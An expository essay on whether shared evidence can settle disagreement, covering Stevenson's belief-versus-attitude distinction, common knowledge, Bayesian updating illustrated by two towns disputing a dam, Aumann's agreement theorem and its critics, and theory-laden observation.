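# Whether shared facts can resolve disagreement when people perceive differently and want different things

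## What it is to share a fact, and where sharing can fail

People who disagree often appeal to the facts, expecting that if both sides looked at the same evidence, they would come to believe the same thing and could then decide together what to do. Philosophers, psychologists, statisticians and economists have asked whether this is true, and researchers now ask it about people and AI systems too. The answer depends largely on what "sharing a fact" means, and on how much a piece of evidence should sway someone who initially doubted the claim it supports.

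Two towns on the same river might disagree about why the downstream town's fishing boats have come home nearly empty for three years. The downstream town lives by fishing. Its people say the dam that the upstream town built ten years ago has killed the fish, and they want the gates open. People upstream, who get their electricity from the dam, blame disease or overfishing and want to keep their power.

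### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The towns disagree about what killed the fish and about what to do with the river. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson distinguished these two kinds of disagreement in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). Disagreement in belief occurs when one person believes a claim and another disbelieves it. Disagreement in attitude, which he still called disagreement in "interest" in 1937, occurs when one person favours something, another is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. In his example, one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony, and they can quarrel about it without disputing any facts.

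The condition that neither is content is important because people often want different things and let the matter rest. Stevenson regarded such people as merely differing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. The two towns cannot let the matter rest, because they share one river. The same entry distinguishes disagreement in attitude from disagreement *about* attitudes. If people downstream think their neighbours care only for cheap power, and the neighbours deny it, that is a disagreement in belief about what the neighbours want.

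Facts can affect attitudes. In Stevenson's example, one friend mentions that Garbo is on at the cinema, and the other replies that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Each hopes the fact will change what the other wants. Where a clash of wishes comes from a difference in belief, agreement on the facts removes it. For example, upstream residents who like having trout in the river may want the gates open once they think the dam is the cause. But Stevenson saw no reason to suppose that every clash is like this. He imagined two people, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold, who know every consequence of a public dole and still disagree over whether it is good. He thought no rational method could then settle the disagreement. The sympathetic one can't prove the other wrong, but can still try to change the other's temperament through persuasion, for instance by describing the sufferings of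 the poor in a moving way.

Some philosophers would draw the line differently from Stevenson. G. E. Moore, who taught at Cambridge when Stevenson studied there, held that a moral judgment is a belief, true or false, about a property that science does not study. A follower of Moore would therefore count part of the argument over the gates as disagreement in belief. But no fish count would settle that part, so in practice evidence about the river can resolve roughly the same parts of the argument on either view.

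Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the case of two medical researchers who both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment works. They might instead agree that each of two treatments would cure the disease it targets, but disagree about which disease should get the money. Most real disputes involve both kinds. In another of Stevenson's cases, a union and a company arguing about wages want opposite things, and they may also disagree about the cost of living and the company's earnings.

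The kind of argument people think they are having affects how they treat each other. *The difference between 'agree to disagree' and 'you're wrong'* (Molnar and Loewenstein, 2026) describes four studies with more than 2,000 American adults. In one, participants recalled a clash of beliefs, and those who thought the other person's belief incorrect remembered being more upset than those who thought it simply different. Remembered quarrels vary in many other ways, so another study provides stronger evidence. Every participant read the same facts about a fictional neighbour who thought a politician corrupt, and the researchers changed only whether they called the neighbour's belief "different" or "incorrect". Participants were substantially more disturbed when it was called "incorrect". Molnar and Loewenstein conclude that people who defend their preferences with facts may turn a dispute over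 priorities into a dispute over who is right, which is harder to tolerate. These were reactions to memories and short stories, and a real quarrel over a river may go differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that more facts will calm a dispute.

### Three senses of a shared fact

In the weakest sense, two people share a fact when it is true for both of them. If the dam depletes the oxygen in the water and the trout eggs die, that is true for both towns, whether or not anyone has noticed. In a stronger sense, both people have observed the fact, as when residents of each town have seen dead fish along their own bank. In the strongest sense, each also knows that the other accepts it.

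The last step matters because people can all know a fact without knowing that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows until somebody says it aloud. It also describes a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown and says that it was his fault. Both already knew that, but he says it so that she will know that he knows. (If these layers continue without end, the result is common knowledge, which a later argument depends on.) An engineer upstream who has privately concluded that the dam did the damage, and tells nobody, is like a waiter who stays silent. The fishermen don't know that he accepts this, so they cannot rely on it, and they will go on collecting proof and paying lawyers to establish something the other side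 no longer doubts.

Psychologists and linguists call what people believe they share their common ground. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with Ken and Maggy, who are to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect this and also believe that they both expect it. Shared experience is one source of common ground. If delegates from both towns stood on the bank and counted dead fish together, each would leave believing that they both knew the total, which separate counts would not have given them even if the totals matched.

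Common ground can be false, however. Stalnaker (2002) describes it as background information that the parties to a conversation *presume* they share, and people can presume the same mistake. If both towns openly agree that the fish began to die in the year the dam closed, but the catch records show that the decline started earlier, the towns share a false belief rather than a fact.

### How evidence moves a belief

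People hold beliefs more or less firmly, though the discussion so far has treated belief as a matter of yes or no. Evidence usually changes how sure people are without settling the matter. Bayesian epistemology represents this firmness as a probability between 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.80 should find 80 dollars an acceptable price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true. This is only a rough guide, since someone who hates gambling may be just as confident and still refuse the ticket.

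A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it after taking the evidence into account. Suppose people downstream give a prior of 0.80 to the claim that the dam killed the fish, and people upstream give it 0.20. Bayesians disagree about whether both can be reasonable. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be unbiased, which roughly means that a person should spread belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them.

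Now a biologist whom both towns trust measures the water below the dam and reports that it holds too little oxygen for trout. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more probable the report is if the dam killed the fish than if something else did. If those probabilities are 0.60 and 0.15, their ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is 4. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 would make the report equally strong evidence, because their ratio is also 4.

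The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.80 means odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4. A prior of 0.20 means odds of 1/4. The rule, one of several forms of Bayes' theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem follows in one step from the more familiar form. The posterior probability of a claim is its prior probability, times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The same formula holds for the claim's denial. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

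In the downstream town, the odds rise from 4 to 16, so the posterior is 16/17, or 0.94. In the upstream town, they rise from 1/4 to 1, so the posterior is 0.50. The gap between the towns shrinks from 0.60 to 0.44. Suppose a second biologist takes new measurements the following summer and reports equally strong evidence.

| | Downstream: odds | Downstream: probability | Upstream: odds | Upstream: probability | Gap in probability |
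|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 4 | 0.80 | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After one report | 16 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| After two reports | 64 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The towns' probabilities are converging, but the downstream odds are sixteen times the upstream odds in every row. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends taking logarithms of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition, so each report adds the same amount wherever a person started. On that scale the distance between the towns never changes. People upstream stay two reports behind, and after both reports they have only reached 0.80, where people downstream began. The gap in probability narrows only because the same step in log odds changes a probability less when it is near 1.

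For the same reason, the gap can widen before it narrows. If two people with priors of 0.20 and 0.01 receive the same first report, their posteriors are 0.50 and about 0.04. The gap grows from 0.19 to 0.46, although both people correctly multiplied their odds by the same factor. A person whose prior is exactly zero will never move, since zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

Two assumptions in the table need checking. One is that the second report counts in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* multiplies the likelihoods of separate observations when they are independent of one another given each hypothesis, which here requires the second biologist to have taken new measurements. If the second biologist had only copied the first one's figures, the report would have added nothing, and a town that multiplied by 4 again would have counted the same evidence twice.

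The other assumption is that both towns accept the figure of 4. People with very different priors can agree on how strongly a claim predicts the evidence if they know, for example, how often such evidence appears when the claim is true. Scientists often design experiments to make such agreement possible. Oxygen records from other rivers, with and without dams, might make it possible here, and any remaining dispute about what the report showed would then come from the priors.

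### Where sharing can fail

The calculation runs smoothly because the example leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice. Trouble can enter at five places:

1. Observation fails when the parties do not take in the same event, for instance because people upstream never walk the stretch of river where the fish die.
2. Interpretation fails when both parties have the same evidence but attach different likelihood ratios to it, because they hold different background beliefs.
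3. Motive gets in the way when a person wants a particular conclusion and handles the evidence in its favour, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.
4. Reporting fails when evidence has to pass through someone who is mistaken, who is lying, or whom the receiver does not trust.
5. The step from fact to action fails when both parties accept the fact and still want different things done about it.

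An honest and accurate report can widen a disagreement when people interpret it differently. Evidence bears on a claim only given certain background beliefs, just as a blood test counts for or against a disease only if one knows how the disease affects the blood. Suppose people upstream believe that hot summers lower the oxygen in any river, dammed or not, and so would have expected the same reading either way. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so they stay at 0.20, while their neighbours move from 0.80 to 0.94. The gap between the two groups grows from 0.60 to 0.74.

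Distrust has a similar effect. Suppose people upstream accept the original figures but think there is a one-half probability that the biologist would have written the same damning report whatever the meter read. The report now has a probability of 0.80 if the dam is to blame and 0.575 if it is not. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.4, and their posterior is only 0.26. An observer who saw their beliefs barely change could not tell from that alone whether they were reading the evidence differently, doubting the biologist, or protecting their electricity. Motive is especially hard to isolate because it can work through the other failures, by making a person quicker to doubt a source or readier to find another explanation. Motive can be innocent, as with the drinkers in the older Stanford entry who want one more beer and form convenient beliefs about when the pub closes.

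The social psychologist Kurt Gray describes such a case in a 2025 Time article adapted from his book *Outraged*. In a representative sample of Americans, 56% said they would respect a political opponent who grounded their views in facts. Yet when his team told supporters of gun control that civilians use guns in self-defence up to a million times a year or more, the supporters replied that the figure missed the whole picture, was beside the point, or was biased. Taken at face value, these are complaints about interpretation, the step from fact to action, and reporting, respectively. But they may all have expressed the same reluctance, and the replies alone are not enough to tell.

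People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the facts. Stevenson held that an ethical dispute ends when attitudes agree, even if some beliefs still differ. After one report, the towns' probabilities are 0.94 and 0.50, and both towns might think a cheap fish ladder is worth building. But they could disagree about tearing down the dam even if both were certain of the cause.

People hold three competing views on how far sharing facts can resolve disagreement. The first, which a mathematical theorem supports, is that honest people who share their evidence must come to agree. The second is that the same evidence means different things to people with different starting points. A starting point is everything a person brings to the evidence: their senses, concepts, prior beliefs, trust in sources, and motives. The third view is that interests and loyalties keep people from agreeing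 even when the evidence should lead them to agree.

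## The view that honest people who share evidence must agree

The two towns read the same reports but ended with different probabilities because they started with different priors. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same prior but different evidence cannot disagree once their opinions are common knowledge, even if they never show each other their evidence.

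This view is more plausible than it sounds, because an honest opinion is itself evidence. If two colleagues both start by giving a claim a probability of 0.50 and one of them now gives it 0.90, she must have seen something that favours it. The other should become more confident even before hearing what it was.

### Aumann's theorem

Suppose two biologists, A and B, want to know when the fish in another river began to decline. The decline began in one of nine years, and at first both think each year is equally likely. A reservoir filled during years 3 and 4, so they ask whether the decline began in either of those years. A's records show only whether it began in years 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. B's records show only whether it began in years 1–4, years 5–8 or year 9.

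In Aumann's terms, the nine years are the possible states of the world, and the claim about the reservoir is the event {3, 4}. Each biologist has an information partition, which divides the states into groups called cells. A person can tell which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within a cell apart. A's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}, and B's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}. A person knows a claim if it is true in every state in their cell. If the decline began in year 1, A knows it began in one of years 1–3. Only year 3 belongs to the event, so A's posterior is 1/3. B knows it began in one of years 1–4. Years 3 and 4 belong to the event, so B's posterior is 1/2.

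Common knowledge has endless layers, but Aumann found a way to check for it without going through them one by one. The check starts with A's cell that contains the true state. It adds every cell of B's that overlaps that cell, then every cell of A's that overlaps those, and continues until there is nothing new to add. A claim is common knowledge if it is true in every state of the resulting set. Here A's cell contains years 1–3, B's cells add year 4, A's add 5 and 6, B's add 7 and 8, and A's add 9. So although both biologists know that the decline did not begin in year 9, this is not common knowledge. B cannot rule out that it began in year 4. If it had begun in year 4, A could not rule out year 6. If it had begun in year 6, B could not rule out year 8, and if it had begun in year 8, A could not rule out year 9.

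The theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. (Aumann also assumes that every combination of cells that could occur has a prior probability above zero.)

The proof is short. Call the event E and the final set M. M consists of whole cells of A's, because the procedure never takes in part of a cell without the rest. Suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior for E is a. Then A's posterior is a in every one of A's cells inside M, so for each such cell C,

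p(E and C) = a × p(C).

Adding these equations over all of A's cells in M gives p(E and M) = a × p(M), and therefore

a = p(E and M) / p(M).

M also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so the same steps give the same fraction for B's posterior, and the two posteriors must be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the same argument for a finite set of states. Aumann published the argument with some diffidence because he thought it was mathematically trivial once the framework was in place.

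Aumann showed that two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. In his example, there are four equally likely states, w, x, y and z, and the event in question is {w, z}. Clara can tell only whether the state is in {w, x} or {y, z}, and David can tell only whether it is in {w, x, y} or is z. The true state is w, so Clara's posterior for the event is 1/2 and David's is 1/3. David knows Clara's posterior because it is 1/2 in every state, and Clara knows David's because it is 1/3 in both w and x. But David cannot rule out y, and in y Clara would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. David therefore does not know that Clara knows his posterior, so their posteriors are not common knowledge and can differ.

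### How an exchange of opinions ends in agreement

Clara and David would not disagree for long if they talked. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis, who were students when they came across Aumann's paper, proved in 1982 that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible states will always reach agreement if they take turns stating their posteriors. They restate the result in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023). The biologists' conversation, when the decline began in year 1, goes like this:

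| Announcement | Years it rules out | Reason | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | A would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | B would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| A: 1/3 | 4 | A would have said 1 | 1–3 |
| B: 1/3 | none | | 1–3 |

B learns nothing new about the fish from A's opening statement, since B already knew that the decline began by year 4. But the statement publicly rules out years 7–9, and B's reply publicly rules out years 5 and 6. If the decline had begun in year 4, A would at first have known only that it began in years 4–6, but could have worked out the year from B's reply and would then have said 1. Instead A says 1/3 again, and this repetition is the only statement in the conversation from which either of them learns anything new about the fish. B learns that the decline did not begin in year 4 and moves from 1/2 to 1/3.

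*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) retells a puzzle in which a public statement of something everyone knows has the same effect. Two children each see mud on the other's forehead but cannot see their own. A teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether they know if their own forehead is muddy. Neither does. Each child then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have known the answer at once, so both foreheads must be muddy.

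Aaronson also explains why such conversations end. As long as the opinions differ, stating them must split at least one cell into smaller ones. Neither person forgets anything, so the smaller cells never merge again, and a finite set of states can be split only a limited number of times.

After the biologist B says 1/2, B thinks there is a three in four chance that A will answer 1/3 and a one in four chance that A will answer 1. The average of those answers is 1/2, which is B's own estimate. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved more generally that with a common prior, nobody can publicly expect the other person's next estimate to be higher or lower than their own on average. B thinks a lower answer is more likely than a higher one, but the small chance of a large rise makes up for it.

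People who agree may still be wrong, and may not have used all their evidence. The biologists settle on a probability of 1/3 for a false claim. Showing each other their records would not have improved their answer, but sharing evidence sometimes does. An online review that borrows the title of the 1982 paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, describes two people who each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they rolled, both give probability 1/6 to the claim that the numbers match, so they already agree and can learn nothing by trading probabilities. If one says "six", the other immediately knows whether the numbers match. Such cases are rare, because even slightly unfair dice would give different probabilities for different rolls and so reveal the numbers.

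### Agreement without a common prior, and the number of messages

People with different priors can still come to agree if they watch the same evidence for long enough. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this happens when two people observe the same endless sequence of data and neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. Each should then be certain that the gap between their forecasts of all future data will shrink towards zero. The towns' probabilities converge in this way because neither town began certain.

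The condition is stricter than it looks, because it also covers claims about the whole infinite sequence. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any run of a thousand tosses is possible. But the first is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 50%, and the second gives that probability zero, so they will always disagree about the chance of heads on the next toss. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and it requires people to agree on how the data bear on the question. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, study what happens when people are unsure what the data mean.

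Aaronson found in 2005 that two people who share a prior need to exchange on the order of 1/ε² bits to agree to within ε with high probability. Up to a constant factor, that is 100 bits to come within 0.10 of each other and 10,000 bits to come within 0.01. The bound does not depend on how much either person knows, so two experts need no more bits than two beginners. Aaronson extended the bound to three or more people, and other researchers have since studied agreement bounds without a common prior.

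He concluded that the difficulty of communicating and computing is not the main barrier to agreement, and that people who want to explain disagreement should look at why priors differ.

### Must reasonable people share a prior?

The economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann's theorem relies on this view, but Aumann saw that the theorem could also count against it, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, often heartily. The economist Stephen Morris later argued that people with a common prior could never disagree in public, but they plainly do, so the assumption of a common prior must miss something important about the world. Other economists have dropped the assumption. *Public Disagreement*, for example, models a population in which people differ in both priors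 and information.

Cowen and Hanson (2004) give the fullest defence of the common prior in *Are Disagreements Honest?*. They imagine John and Mary, who look out of nearby windows and see the same car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. If Mary wants the truth, she has no good reason to favour her impression simply because it is hers. She may have better eyesight, but then John should also give her impression more weight. If they are unsure whose eyes are better, they can pool what they know about that too. It would be disturbing if a witness's testimony or a juror's verdict depended on personal traits unrelated to information about the crime.

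Cowen and Hanson also argue from how people treat a single mind. We expect someone's beliefs today to follow from yesterday's beliefs plus whatever she has learned since, so we require her earlier and later selves to share a prior. If we require this because the earlier self causes the later one, the same reasoning applies to parents and children, and eventually to everyone with a common ancestor. Most people reject that conclusion and accept that people can have different priors from conception. But DNA has far too little room to encode an opinion on every topic that people argue about. It could plausibly encode the belief that one reasons better than other people, and that belief, combined with chance differences in how people first encounter a subject, could produce endless disagreements.

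Cowen and Hanson think the belief that one reasons better than others is hard to defend as a prior. Suppose John believes he reasons better than Mary, yet accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have believed that Mary reasons better. Facts about their experience and education may help to predict which of them is right, but once those are known, the fact that he is John adds nothing. People recognise this when they criticise others, such as a manager who assigns himself the most important sales presentation. So Cowen and Hanson tentatively call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break a standard they hold others to, not that they lie.

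Robin Hanson has a further argument, first published in 2006, about where priors come from. If you learned that someone had put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would want to change it back. Hanson's *Rationality Requires Common Priors* generalises from this example. If a prior must fit with what a person believes about its origin, then someone who keeps a prior different from everyone else's must believe that a special process tied theirs to the truth and did not do the same for other people's. Ordinary genetic inheritance does not support that belief.

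In an online debate, one participant argued that priors are open to discussion, since philosophers who prefer different priors usually have reasons they can exchange. The participant added that adults come to a dispute with opinions already shaped by decades of experience, rather than true first opinions. Much of that experience is similar, so they might agree if they could put all of it together properly. A critic replied that such a discussion makes progress only if the parties already agree on what counts as a reason or as evidence. If one person treats the Bible as evidence and the other does not, they may disagree about standards of evidence just as they disagreed about the original question.

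The same debate included an argument from betting. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if the dam killed the fish. While the towns still hold their priors of 0.80 and 0.20, a bookmaker can buy the ticket from someone upstream for 25 dollars and sell it to someone downstream for 75. Both townspeople think they have a bargain, but together they lose 50 dollars to the bookmaker whatever happened to the fish. The loss shows irrationality only if the towns have reason to act as a single bettor with shared money. Another participant pointed out that the argument also works only for claims that somebody can eventually settle.

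These arguments make it hard to justify favouring a prior merely because it is one's own, but they do not show which prior everyone should adopt instead. Two people could accept all of Hanson's reasoning and still have no agreed way to choose a common prior.

### What the theorem assumes about other people

Even people who share a prior may fail to agree if they are unsure about each other. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four things that Aumann's proof requires to be common knowledge but that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out: which prior people share, that everyone updates on it by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, and that everyone updates only on true claims.

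Relaxing any one of these allows two people to have the same prior, reason correctly from true evidence, have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, and still disagree. The prior is the clearest example. Suppose two engineers share a prior but neither is sure that they do. When one gives a claim a probability of 0.90, the other can attribute some of that confidence to an unusual prior instead of unseen evidence, and so has less reason to change their own estimate. The standard argument for common priors is that people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. Lederman points out that this supports at most the claim that rational people share a prior, not that they know they do.

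Lederman is reluctant to call scientists irrational if they still disagree after arguing in person and in print for decades, or jurors if they still disagree after sincerely debating a verdict. Such people may know each other's opinions as thoroughly as anyone can. His examples show that they need not be irrational, even if they have the same prior. The examples don't show how many real disagreements arise in this way.

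According to Cowen and Hanson, John and Mary's opinions can differ only slightly if each sees only a small probability that either of them is dishonest or misheard the other. Geanakoplos (1989) worked out which mistakes people can make in processing information and still be unable to agree to disagree.

But disagreement can turn a small doubt about someone into a large one. *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited* gives an example in which A and B each consult a private source about one coin toss. Each source is right 99% of the time. A's source says heads and B's says tails. If A trusted B's reasoning completely, the two reports would cancel out and A would give heads 0.50. Suppose, however, that A gives B only an 80% chance of being rational on this subject, and thinks that an irrational B would announce 99% confidence in tails no matter what. A then has four possibilities to consider:

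| B's reasoning | Coin | Probability, including B's report of tails |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Heads | 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.00792 |
| Rational | Tails | 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00792 |
| Irrational | Heads | 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.198 |
| Irrational | Tails | 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 |

After dividing by the total, 0.21584, A gives tails a probability of about 0.046, up from 0.01, and gives a probability of about 0.93 that B is irrational, up from 0.20. B reasons the same way about A, so the main effect of sharing their honest opinions is that each trusts the other less.

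This is an extreme case, since an irrational B always says what A is most disposed to reject. A reader of the example also objected that it only explains one disagreement by another, because people's estimates of each other's trustworthiness should converge too. The objection has some force, since A and B are each certain of their own rationality and doubtful of the other's, which is the self-favouring prior that Cowen and Hanson criticise. Aumann himself thought such mistrust might explain why people who respect each other still disagree, since they may suspect each other of systematic biases and not just arithmetic errors.

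### Does lasting disagreement show that someone is not seeking the truth?

The blogger Zack Davis thinks that honest people who share their evidence must agree. He starts with two people at a bus stop where buses come every half hour. One has no idea when the next bus is due, so she thinks it is equally likely to come at any time in the next thirty minutes. The other has just looked at the timetable and says six minutes. She adopts his belief at once, and neither would call this a disagreement. If she had seen a different timetable that said twenty minutes, they would conclude that one of the timetables was out of date, and both would expect the bus in either about six minutes or about twenty. Neither would favour a timetable just because they had read it themselves.

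By contrast, most disagreements that people care about are lasting and predictable. When John says the car is six years old and Mary says three, Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will still be above three. Hanson's result rules this out for people who share a common prior and use each other's opinions properly. Davis infers that at least one party to a typical disagreement is behaving as if they had some goal other than the truth. He thinks an ordinary bias is enough, without any deliberate lying, as when a founder sincerely believes their company is the best in its field.

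Davis warns against settling factual disputes by compromise. Suppose Jade sees 20% of non-green things as green, and Ruby sees 20% of non-red things as red. When they look at a series of grey objects, Jade thinks 20% are green and none are red, and Ruby thinks 20% are red and none are green. A well-meaning friend tells them to trust each other more. Ruby cares most about the objects she thinks are red, so Jade gives way on those, and in return Ruby gives way on the ones Jade thinks are green. They end up agreeing that 20% of the objects are green and 20% are red, when all of them are grey. They would have done better to keep their own views and compare the objects with colour swatches.

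The warning about compromise seems right, but the inference about truth-seeking is hasty. When the theorem's conclusion fails, any of its several premises may be false. Two people may have different priors, or may share a prior without knowing it. Two honest people will also fail to agree if one wrongly suspects the other of lying. One of Davis's readers added that people often stop before sharing all their evidence because it would take too long or because some of it is secret.

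Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis give a stronger reason for caution by proving that any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation, provided nobody disagrees with a speaker who has claimed complete certainty. Two rational people might both give a probability of 1/4 for several rounds and then both switch to 3/4. They might also repeat two different numbers for any number of rounds before agreeing. So nobody can tell from a transcript alone that one of the speakers is biased. Davis's case has to rest on a pattern across many conversations. If Mary can predict in argument after argument whether John's estimate will be above or below hers, unusual evidence is no longer a plausible explanation, though different priors still are.

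Davis contrasts finding out the truth, where he thinks people's interests do not conflict, with sharing housework, where they do. One critic replied that reporting one's beliefs honestly is already a form of cooperation. A person in a contest has no reason to give away an advantage in information, and may have good reason to mislead. The theorem therefore assumes cooperation that a real dispute may lack, though this does not refute what Davis says about honest people.

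Another critic objected that Aumann's theorem describes where ideal reasoners end up but doesn't give ordinary people a practical way to get there. Aaronson's bound limits the number of messages, but each message requires calculating what the speaker must have seen. This critic calculated that it would take 236,864 rounds of a computer subroutine just to have a 50% chance of ending up within 50 percentage points of each other. According to the review of the 1982 paper, people face a similar problem, since they may hear "70%" and have no idea what evidence it implies. It is usually easier for people to show each other the evidence.

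*Aumann-agreement is common* (2023) reverses Davis's observation. It describes a holiday in Norway on which the travellers took other people's word for the ferry times, the sights and the history of a famous raft voyage, almost always without checking. Until the travellers read the timetable, they and the ferry company assigned different probabilities to a departure at a given hour, which counts as a disagreement in Aumann's sense. Disagreements like this are resolved constantly, and nobody remembers them as disagreements. The ones people remember are those that lasted, often because the parties did not trust each other, so they are a poor sample. Taking other people's word can also spread mistakes. The railway's website kept offering tickets for a flooded line, and the travellers believed it until somebody told them otherwise.

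This weakens any claim that people are generally bad at agreeing. It is a weaker reply to Davis, who had already set aside disagreements that end quickly. However, a disagreement about a ferry timetable differs from one about a dam in trust, evidence and prior beliefs as well as in what people want, so comparing them cannot show which of these keeps the dam dispute going.

### Disagreement between equals

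Philosophers have studied the same problem without assuming a common prior. They ask how a person should respond to disagreement from an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter.

Adam Elga defended what he called the equal weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight watch the finish of a horse race and name different winners. Before the race, each would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be right. Elga thinks they should say the same afterwards. If one of them instead favoured her own judgment each time, she could conclude after many such disputes that she was the better judge, which would be absurd because her only evidence would be that her friend kept disagreeing with her.

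Two people who give each other's opinions equal weight can both end up more confident than either was alone. Suppose they share a prior of 0.50 and each independently finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which brings each of them to 0.80. When they pool their evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, and both should move to 0.94. Averaging their opinions would leave them at 0.80, which reflects only one of the two pieces of evidence.

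Thomas Kelly replied that the equal weight view gives too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose oxygen records, read correctly, support a probability of 0.30 that a dam is to blame, but two engineers misread them and arrive at 0.70 and 0.90. Splitting the difference at 0.80 makes them no more reasonable, because it does not correct the mistake they both made. Kelly holds that people should consider all their evidence, which includes both the records and the fact that a capable colleague read them differently. Someone who read the records correctly may then be entitled to revise their estimate less than someone who did not. But both will think they read the records correctly, which is why Elga wanted a rule that did not depend on knowing who was right.

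Elga doubted that his rule would often apply to moral and political disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about those too, and so has no reason to regard the other as a peer.

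## The view that the same evidence means different things from different starting points

Elga's remark about abortion applies to evidence as well as to people. Opponents who disagree about many connected questions tend to interpret a new report differently because each relies on their other beliefs to interpret it. If so, honest people could share everything they know and still disagree widely. Some philosophers go further, arguing that such people may not even observe the same things.

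### Does observation depend on theory?

Ishida and Tsugita recount in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness* that the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson attacked the assumption that observation is neutral between theories in the 1950s. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who thinks the sun circles the earth, sees the sun climb, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a sun that stays still. The historian Thomas Kuhn made a similar claim about scientific revolutions in 1962. Antoine Lavoisier saw oxygen where Joseph Priestley saw air without phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought escaped from burning things.

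The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An observation can count for or against a theory only once somebody describes it. A patch of light on the retina neither agrees nor disagrees with anything.
2. Describing something takes concepts, and concepts bring beliefs with them. To call a trout "suffocated" is to assume something about how gills work.
3. Those beliefs often belong to the theory in dispute.
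4. People with rival theories therefore describe the same scene differently, and have no neutral observation to settle the matter.

The third premise is the weak one, because an observation can depend on theory without depending on the theory in dispute. An oxygen meter's reading depends on chemistry, but both towns accept that chemistry, so they can still use the reading as common evidence about the dam.

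A stronger version of the argument holds that beliefs change the experience itself as well as how people describe it. Ishida and Tsugita separate these two claims, and the best-known reply is to the claim about experience. In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) appealed to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines looks longer because the strokes at its ends angle away from it. Someone who measures the lines knows that they are equal, yet one still looks longer. If beliefs shaped visual experience, this knowledge should have made the lines look equal.

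Jerry Fodor argued that vision is a module, a mental system that cannot draw on most of what a person believes. Clarke (2021) notes that Fodor called this isolation "the essence" of modularity. If so, two people with the same visual system who look at the same scene should make the same observations, whatever theories they hold.

Churchland (1988) answered that even a sealed visual system would not give knowledge a neutral foundation, because it might have built-in assumptions, which would not be neutral just because everyone shared them. He also thought the system was almost certainly not sealed. For example, people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down learn to get about normally. Fodor (1988) replied that enough neutral observation remains for people to discover their perceptual biases and correct them, using theories whose support does not depend on those biases. For instance,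 people can measure the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler and learn that they are the same length, even though they look different.

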